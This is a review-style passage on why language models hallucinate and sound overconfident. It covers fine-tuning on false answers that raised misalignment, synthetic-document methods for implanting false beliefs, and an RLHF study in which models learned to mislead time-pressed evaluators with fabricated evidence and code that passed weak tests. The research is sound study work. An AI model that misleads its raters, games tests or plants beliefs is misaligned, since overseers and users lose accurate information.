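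Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how many of the facts appeared just once. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the bound.

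The bound concerns rare, arbitrary facts. Texts mention the capitals of countries so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Books and articles are also usually mentioned in several places, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from how the model stores its training data. The theorem assumes error-free text, so it doesn't cover the myth about window glass, which is a common error in the training data.

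It also applies only to models that still match the distribution of their training text, as base models roughly do. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can learn to abstain when it is uncertain. Learning to abstain requires a training criterion other than matching text.

### The same loss on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning creates a similar problem, because the person who wrote an example answer may know things that the model does not. If an example gives the birthday of someone the model has never read about, the model can lower its loss by memorising the date or by giving more probability to dates in general whenever a question asks for a birthday. Memorising the date helps only with that person, but the habit of answering with a date carries over to everyone else. On this argument, imitating people who knew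 the answers teaches a model to assert things it does not know in the same assured tone, even though nobody rewards it for guessing.

Several teams made versions of this argument before 2025. Gudibande and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its factual accuracy. This shows that models can pick up a style without the knowledge behind it, but not that imitation made them less truthful. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models became more prone to hallucinate as they learned new facts during fine-tuning. Miao and Kearns cite Kang and colleagues (2024) for a similar finding about unfamiliar examples.

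Miao and Kearns fine-tuned older, small language models on biographies of invented people, so every fact was new to the models. The models learned faster and wrote fewer false biographies when more of the examples were repeated, which shows that how often each fact appears matters during fine-tuning too. The experiments cannot show whether unfamiliar facts do more harm than familiar ones, because they included no familiar facts.

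The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated the models. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about the few people in those examples. In T5-small, a small model, this reduced the rate of false statements by roughly 40%. Its accuracy at completing prompts such as a name followed by "'s birthday is" hardly changed, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. In two GPT-2 models, however, the same late repetition increased false statements, and only repetition at the start of training reduced them, by 8% to 10%. The bound allows for a reduction but does not explain why the timing matters.

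If the trouble comes from a mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's, developers could choose examples that reflect what the model knows. The *K2-Horizon* team kept only attempts that were fully correct or declined to answer, which is a step in this direction if the attempts came from a model with similar knowledge.

The mismatch can also run the other way, when an example is false and the model has the right answer. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the openly available model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer named Madrid, and an extreme one said that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. In mathematics and trivia, their instructions for writing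 both the wrong answers and a comparison set of correct ones ruled out hedges and disclaimers.

After this training, the model's answers to new questions in the same subjects were about as wrong as those it had trained on. But when given a choice between a true and a false answer, it still assigned the true one a higher probability. The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. The more wrong the training answers were, the harder it was for the probe to distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. Because these two measures of what the model "believes" disagree, they don't establish that it knew the truth and merely said something else. Its written answers were still clearly a poor guide to which option it ranked as more likely.

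The training also had effects far outside these subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked the models unrelated questions and had automated graders look for misaligned answers (roughly, those showing harmful or deceptive aims). For models trained on wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. The team also measured signs of eight character traits in the models' internal activity. Signs of overconfidence, dishonesty and manipulative scheming increased most, and they increased further as the training answers became more wrong. A lack of hedges cannot explain that trend in mathematics and trivia, since the instructions forbade hedging at every level. However, the study does not report whether the models' answers to ordinary questions also sounded more certain.

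A narrower experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote two sets of training examples. They wrote one set under instructions to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the other from a coherent story in which the false outcome had really happened. They removed the instructions from both sets before training. Both sets led the model to state the falsehood, but the story-based examples generally left it with a weaker internal preference for the true outcome and produced fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 events. The researchers suspect that the misalignment comes from the conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true. Their evidence is mostly a correlation across the 12 events, and they tested only one fine-tuning method, on models from two families.

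## Formal style as a learned sign of reliability

When a myth and its correction are equally common in the training text, the next-word loss does not directly favour either, but a model may still come to prefer one because of its style. Most claims in a physics textbook also appear in encyclopaedias, lecture notes and exam answers, while many claims in a novel appear nowhere else. Learning this difference helps a model predict text, and may also lead it to give a new claim more weight in textbook prose than in a chatty post. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis in *Formality is Favored*.

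Consistency here means agreement with the rest of the data, whether or not the data are right. A false story repeated in the same form across many textbooks is still consistent, like the coherent errors that Krestnikov studied. The hypothesis also does not require any reward for tone, because a formal page's advantage comes from what the model has already learned about similar pages.

### Conflicting biographies of invented people

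Li and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 invented people, so no model could have learned about them beforehand. They gave each person a date and place of birth, a university, a subject of study and an employer, then made up a second version in which all five details were different. They used GPT-4 to help write 50 templates in each of several styles. To compare newspapers with novels, for example, they wrote one version of each person's details in newspaper style and the other in the style of a novel, five times each.

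The team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on this text. They then recorded which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability when the versions were stated in short sentences. The table shows how often this was the version from the first-named style.

| Styles compared | Plain test sentences | Novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 64.8% |
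| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 49.3% |

A score of 50% means no preference. Newspapers and scientific reports both beat novels and social media by modest margins. In a separate comparison, biographies with good spelling beat misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. These are averages, and results differ widely by type of fact. With plain test sentences, newspapers beat novels 80.1% of the time on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers.

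Plain test sentences might resemble newspaper prose and so favour whatever the model learned from it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. The averages barely changed, so the wording of the test doesn't explain the overall preference. It did affect the scores for some kinds of fact. Newspapers' score against novels fell to 57.0% on birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on subjects of study.

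Other models showed the preference too. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, favored newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, and two Chinese models tested in Chinese did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

Even without a conflicting version, LLaMA-2-7B learned the facts faster from newspaper and scientific text and ended up answering more questions about them correctly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the same preference, but a simpler explanation is that informal templates may be harder to learn from. One novel-style template, for example, opens with "Once upon a time" and works the date and place of birth into a flourish about destiny.

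### Changing the evidence behind a style

To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues controlled how well different sources agreed with other text. They attributed biographies to invented newspapers in two groups, A and B. For some people, they added neutrally worded biographies, with up to nine supporting group A's version for each one supporting group B's. The remaining people had only two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

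When the two groups had equal backing, the model showed almost no preference between their accounts of these remaining people. The more the extra biographies favoured group A, the more often the model also favoured A's accounts of these people, although no extra text supported those accounts. The sign of reliability could be subtle. In one variant, every biography cited the same fictional publication, and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

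The same method also changed the model's preference for newspapers over novels. When both styles had equal backing, the score was close to 50%, and when novels had nine times as much backing, the preference reversed. If novel-style templates were just harder to learn from, the model should still have preferred newspapers when the backing was equal. It therefore seems to have used style as a sign of agreement.

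These experiments show that fine-tuning on artificial biographies can create, remove or reverse such a preference. They don't show that the original preference arose this way during training on the web. To test that, researchers would have to train large models from scratch on text in which formal pages agree with other pages to varying degrees, which Li and colleagues did not attempt because of the cost. If their hypothesis is right, quality filters may strengthen the preference, because more of the remaining text would support the claims on formal pages. Because the researchers wrote the test sentences themselves, the experiments measure only which claim a model prefers, not the tone in which it would state that claim.

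Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already found a similar effect with meaningless signs. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and gave a Pythia model definitions stating who each alias was, each preceded by a random string. Definitions with one string always fitted the questions and answers in the training text, while those with another never did.

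The researchers then trained the model on new definitions alone, with nothing to check them against. When it later answered questions, it relied more on the new definitions that carried the reliable string, even though it had learned to predict both kinds about equally well, with practically the same loss. The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, definitions with an entirely new string did better than those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a comparable experiment, in which models learned to give the same answers as the more reliable of two invented news sources.

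### Truthful and untruthful personas

Formality may be only one of several features that distinguish a type of author. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group authors who write alike and agree on many facts into "personas". One persona might cover news organisations and health agencies, and another might cover conspiracy sites. The model infers from the wording of a prompt which persona fits, then continues as such an author would. This hypothesis is about which absorbed claims a model repeats in a given context, whereas Li and colleagues' is about which claims it absorbs.

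Joshi and colleagues first studied Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity after it read a question but before it answered. The probe predicted better than chance whether the answer would be true. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%.

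Fine-tuning the model on true answers to some of the questions also made it more truthful on the others, although the questions had no facts in common. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 7%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. A shared persona would explain these results, but the model might instead have learned a shortcut, since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

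Joshi and colleagues then trained small models on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some authors were mostly truthful about every operator and others mostly untruthful, the model extended an author's habits to an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was truthful about a different set of operators, the model failed to do this and gave mostly false answers for the most truthful author.

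These results suggest that models can treat truthfulness as a trait of authors, but they don't isolate the effect of style. In the arithmetic experiment, a label identified each author. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the features real authors share may be spurious. If formality is an important one, a question written in textbook prose could lead a model to repeat errors from textbooks as well as facts. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that, with enough training, models also develop a signal of truth that does not depend on wording. But their artificial language had no styles, so it cannot show whether a model would rely on that signal or on style when a formal document is false.

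### Documents openly marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that a plain warning that a document is false often made no difference, although it ought to matter a great deal if a model gives less weight to text that looks unreliable. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and another model then trains on them. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible news, and others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

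By "belief", the researchers mean that the model treats a claim as it treats facts from its original training. They measured this in several ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** One model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. It then had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
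- **Internal activity.** They checked whether a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements would classify the implanted claim as true.

Plausible claims generally passed these tests, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

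The team then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false statements. The warnings weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised them as false. So it could understand the warnings, but they didn't stop it from absorbing the claims during training.

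Implanting false beliefs failed completely in only one condition. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false facts were true, then removed the instruction before testing. The model no longer showed belief in any of the claims. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents reduced belief without eliminating it.

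Signs of authority in the documents also mattered little. Belief was about the same whether the documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also often made the documents more generic, and the test with the clearest drop itself used highly technical text. Stating the claim more directly and keeping to the same background story had a much larger effect.

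These findings count against a strong version of Li and colleagues' hypothesis, but the two sets of experiments are compatible. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each version of an invented life had the same number of biographies, so style could determine which version the model favored. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents all supported the same claim, so the model could not learn that warnings accompany claims that other documents contradict. Style may therefore matter mainly when rival claims have similar amounts of support.

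### Weighing sources while reading

A model can also encounter conflicting claims in its prompt, for instance when a search tool supplies several web pages. It can then compare the sources, name them or reject them, because the prompt contains both the claims and their sources. A claim learned in training affects the answer only through the model's parameters, and the model often cannot identify which document it came from.

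*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compares putting a false fact in a model's prompt with training the model on documents about that fact. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words, and found terms such as "false" and "wrong" more often than when the prompt contained no fact. After training, the model stated the same fact as its own knowledge, and such terms became rare. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that models often abandoned beliefs from a prompt when challenged but kept beliefs from training. However, their ordinary probe classified many claims from prompts as true, so measures of internal activity give conflicting results about what a prompt changes.

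In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models choose between sources in a prompt. They wrote pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and assigned each fact to an invented source. They put the facts in tables to keep writing style out of the comparison, then measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social-media users with more followers.

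Repetition could overturn this ranking. When a table from one social-media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a conflicting table from a government agency. When a single table named two social-media users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's table. This suggests that the repeated text had more influence than the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues told the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

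Models also respond to the style of text in their prompts. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) reports an experiment in which models were given information that contradicted what they knew, presented as Twitter posts, blogs, news reports or research papers. Every model's accuracy fell at each step from Twitter posts to research papers. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, however, Guan (2026) attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader, and most of the six models tested rated the spiritual leader's statements as more credible, whereas people had favoured the physicist's. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most models favoured the physicist. Guan used only two statements of each kind, but the results suggest that a source's authority depends on how well the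 source fits the subject.

Misleading context can cause a model to give wrong answers even to questions it consistently answers correctly without it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading context. Across four models, answers were more likely to stay correct when the model also knew related facts, though Xu and colleagues did not test popular myths.

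### A reasonable inference or an exploitable flaw

The interventions by Li and colleagues suggest that models make reasonable use of formal style as an imperfect cue to reliability, because their preference for formal text changed with the evidence. But a sensible reader would also heed a warning that a document is false, and the model in Slocum and colleagues' experiments absorbed the claims even though it could recognise such warnings. Training may therefore produce the same pattern as a judgement about reliability without the model assessing each document as a reader would.

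The cue is also easy to fake on a single subject. In the invented collection of a thousand documents described earlier, 360 of the 400 formal ones are true. If someone adds ten false formal pages about an obscure company, the share of formal documents that are true falls only from 90% to 88%. Formal style remains a good sign overall, so training would do little to reduce a model's reliance on it, even though those ten pages may be almost all the formal text about that company.

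Formal style is cheap to imitate. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating 40,000 documents about one claim costs roughly $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. But those documents made up half of the fine-tuning examples, and they would make up only about two parts in a million of a ten-trillion-token training set. The experiments therefore don't show that an outsider could implant a claim by publishing such pages on the web. Someone who tried might also gain more from publishing many pages than from making them look authoritative, because famous names added little to the documents' effect and repetition easily overrode official sources in prompts.

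## Why human raters credit confident answers

Filters and next-word prediction can give a model an expert's tone. Raters who judge answers by how they sound then reward that tone directly in preference-based training. Confidence here means how certain the wording sounds.

### Two explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that raters treat confidence as a sign of truth. They want the true answer but cannot check it in the time they have, and people who sound sure are often right. The other is that raters like confident answers, perhaps because these are easier to read, and would still prefer them if they knew the facts.

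To see how the explanations differ, suppose that a rater scores each answer by

score = 10p + t

where p is the probability, in the rater's judgement, that the answer is true, and t is a bonus for confident wording. If confidence is only a stand-in, a confident tone raises p, and t is zero. If raters only have a taste for it, tone doesn't affect p, and t is positive. In the invented example below, a rater who knows nothing about old windows either thinks an assured answer 80% likely to be true and a hesitant one 60%, or thinks both 70% likely and adds 2 points for the assured tone.

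| What the rater knows | Stand-in: assured answer | Stand-in: hesitant answer | Taste: assured answer | Taste: hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Only the hesitant answer is true | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Both answers are true | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

An uninformed rater prefers the confident answer by 2 points whether they treat confidence as a sign of accuracy or simply like it, so we can't use these choices to distinguish the two explanations. If raters treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, it should change how accurate they think an answer is, but stop mattering once they know the facts. If they simply like confidence, it should not affect their estimates of accuracy, and they should still prefer the confident answer when they know both answers are true. That preference might be reasonable, because a needless hedge makes a true answer less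 useful. For an informed rater to choose a false answer because it sounds confident, the bonus for confidence would have to exceed 10 points here.

If raters use confidence as a substitute for accuracy they can't easily check, then more time, better tools or expert raters should help. These measures would do less if raters simply prefer a confident tone. In that case, developers might instead have raters score accuracy separately from general quality.

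### Confident advisers and witnesses

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one, and according to Wake Forest University, two thirds would rather have hired that adviser.

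The students also thought the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call people's tendency to infer knowledge and accuracy from confidence the confidence heuristic. It is a form of the stand-in explanation, since the students' beliefs about accuracy changed along with their preferences.

If people rely on confidence because they take it for a sign of accuracy, they should stop when it proves misleading. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of their experiments, in which people at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both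 witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. A simple taste for confidence would not produce this reversal. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

People give less credit to confident advisers who are wrong, but only when evidence of accuracy is easy to get. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was on average either 95% or 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five estimates, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. In a second study, feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, and confident advisers were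 influential whether or not they were right. Confidence also discouraged checking, as participants were less interested in buying data on the past performance of more confident advisers.

Checking a model's answers takes time, and the people who rate them may never learn whether the answer they chose was right.

Some psychological evidence suggests that people do not generally dislike uncertain advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said that they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked "probably"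 from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people tended to follow a numerical forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is.

A hedge may therefore hurt an adviser mainly when it suggests ignorance. But in these studies people were forecasting events, and nobody can be certain about the future. The question about old windows has a known answer, so a hedge there is more likely to look like a gap in the adviser's knowledge. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) offers some support for this distinction. In that study, reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain.

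### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the central early experiment on raters of language models. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, on the resulting 1,500 outputs. One group looked for errors, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

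Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error or a misrepresentation of the user's request. It leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresentations, crowdworkers | Misrepresentations, researchers |
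|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they would have caught at most about 9% of the false assertive answers, compared with 57% of the false cautious ones. These figures are upper limits because some of the reports may have been false alarms, and they are rough because the two groups did not check the same number of outputs.

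The researchers' figures are also uncertain. If they divided their 300 outputs evenly among the five conditions, each percentage is based on about 60 outputs, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is fewer than ten errors. The researchers also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures are based on more outputs. Even without the researchers' figures, they show that people reported about three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones.

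Length might explain part of the difference. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so a hurried worker could check a larger share of each answer. But a worker who checked a fixed number of claims per answer should have found errors about as often in long answers as in short ones, unless the claims in the long answers were more accurate. The researchers' checks suggest that the claims in long answers were no more accurate.

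These results fit the stand-in explanation, since tone changed what raters believed about the facts. It is less clear that the raters were unable to check, because their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair. They could have checked a doubtful claim or two, but probably not all of them. If people check confident sources less, as Sah and colleagues found, an assertive answer would also have made the raters less likely to check at all.

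An authoritative tone seems to have affected these judgements through its assertiveness, not its difficult vocabulary. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones, while the researchers found errors in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively. Difficult language therefore did not make the crowdworkers overlook more errors.

Raters' opinions of overall quality are harder to interpret. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive relationship. Hosking and colleagues point out that they cannot easily tell whether raters give higher scores to assertive answers or see good answers as more assertive. The task also asked people how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, which adds to the difficulty because a good answer may well be more persuasive.

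The hidden instructions help with this problem because the researchers chose them before anyone rated the answers. The assertive instruction slightly raised quality scores, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores. But the instructions changed content as well as tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark this answer down without any bias against hedging.

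Earlier in the work, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered an output's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Crowdworkers had also identified the errors, so the small effect partly reflects the factual errors they missed and does not show how raters treat an answer they know to be false.

Raters who had just checked outputs for errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely. This suggests that factual errors have a small effect on scores partly because raters don't look for them. But raters may also have taken the checklist as a guide to what they should care about, so the result does not settle whether they lacked knowledge or had different priorities.

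Training on such ratings may also make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the models came from different companies and differed in other ways.

### How readers interpret "sure" and "not sure"

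Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. They saw the model's explanation for each answer but not the probability the model assigned to it. Most had little specialist knowledge, and those given short-answer questions were told not to look anything up.

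People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that was missing from the explanations.

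In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and had them begin by saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They assigned these styles independently of how likely each answer was to be right. People believed "sure" explanations most and "not sure" ones least. They also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

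The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "not sure" went with answers to which the model gave a low probability. In these cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the stand-in explanation, because readers treated a hedge as information and did better when the information was good. It also means that relying on confidence can be reasonable, since it helps when a model's wording reflects its internal probability.

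If raters use confidence as a stand-in for accuracy, expertise should weaken the effect. Steyvers and colleagues divided participants by whether they expected to get more or less than half of the questions on a topic right. Those who expected to get more than half right were no better at judging the model's accuracy. But this split relied on participants' own estimates of their knowledge rather than a test, and the median estimate was at most 45% on any topic. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a physicist would judge an answer about glass. Participants also estimated accuracy but never chose which answer they liked, so the study cannot rule out that people like confident answers as well as believing them more.

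### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If raters cannot check an answer, training on their judgements could produce mistakes that are harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference-based training that uses a reward model. In the first of two tasks, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

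For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

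| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the detection rate fell from 59% to about 35%. The models hardly became more accurate, yet people approved of their answers more often overall. Lack of time is a more likely reason for these mistakes than a taste for confident prose, since the readers had money at stake in identifying the correct answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too many to read carefully in three minutes, and the readers used all the time they had.

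Wen and colleagues found that the trained models, besides sounding more certain, invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed the tests that people wrote for them. Because programs contain no hedges to remove, the programming result is about hard-to-detect errors rather than tone.

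The paper describes its training as a standard procedure, but other researchers who later examined the code found what they considered major bugs. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check an argument against it. The model under training saw only a short piece from the beginning. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to determine the right answer for 86% to 89% of the passages. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. With so little information, the model could hardly improve by being right, so its main way to earn reward was to sound plausible.

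The re-examination corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences. The researchers gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new prompts may explain why accuracy stopped falling. They did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors would be more convincing than before.

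In a published reply, the original team said that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They argued that human raters in a hurry cannot check a long article either, and that cutting long texts is common in training software. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended because they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. But the original paper did not mention that the reward models lacked the passage, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally provide it.

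The dispute is mostly about training. It weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes a model produce false but well-argued answers, at least in the reading task, but it does not change the finding that people given three minutes accepted many such answers. The programming experiment had milder flaws. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The researchers who found these flaws doubted that they accounted for most of the effect, but did not rerun the experiment.

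### The claim that raters punish uncertainty

*The Polite Liar* claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. It argues that training on these choices creates a system in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that the model is not rewarded for being right. The paper describes itself as conceptual and reports no experiments of its own, so its claim about raters depends on the studies it cites.

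The studies the paper cites give it little direct support. For the claim that people prefer confident answers, it cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by Stiennon and colleagues, who had people compare summaries of online posts and news articles and did not set out to compare hedged answers with confident ones. For the claim that rewarding "I don't know" makes models more truthful but also makes them seem less helpful, it cites *Truthful AI* (2021) by Evans and colleagues, which mainly discusses how to develop and govern honest systems.

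A third source, a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, did find that evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers, for both quality and empathy. But as *The Polite Liar* itself notes, the study did not assess accuracy separately, so it cannot show that evaluators gave up accuracy for style. A chatbot's answers can also differ from a busy physician's in many ways besides confidence.

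Hosking and colleagues, whom the paper does not cite, provide better evidence that raters trust assertive answers too much. But outputs in which their crowdworkers found factual errors received slightly lower quality scores, which contradicts the claim that truth has no effect. Studies by Gaertig and Simmons also make it doubtful that people punish every expression of uncertainty.

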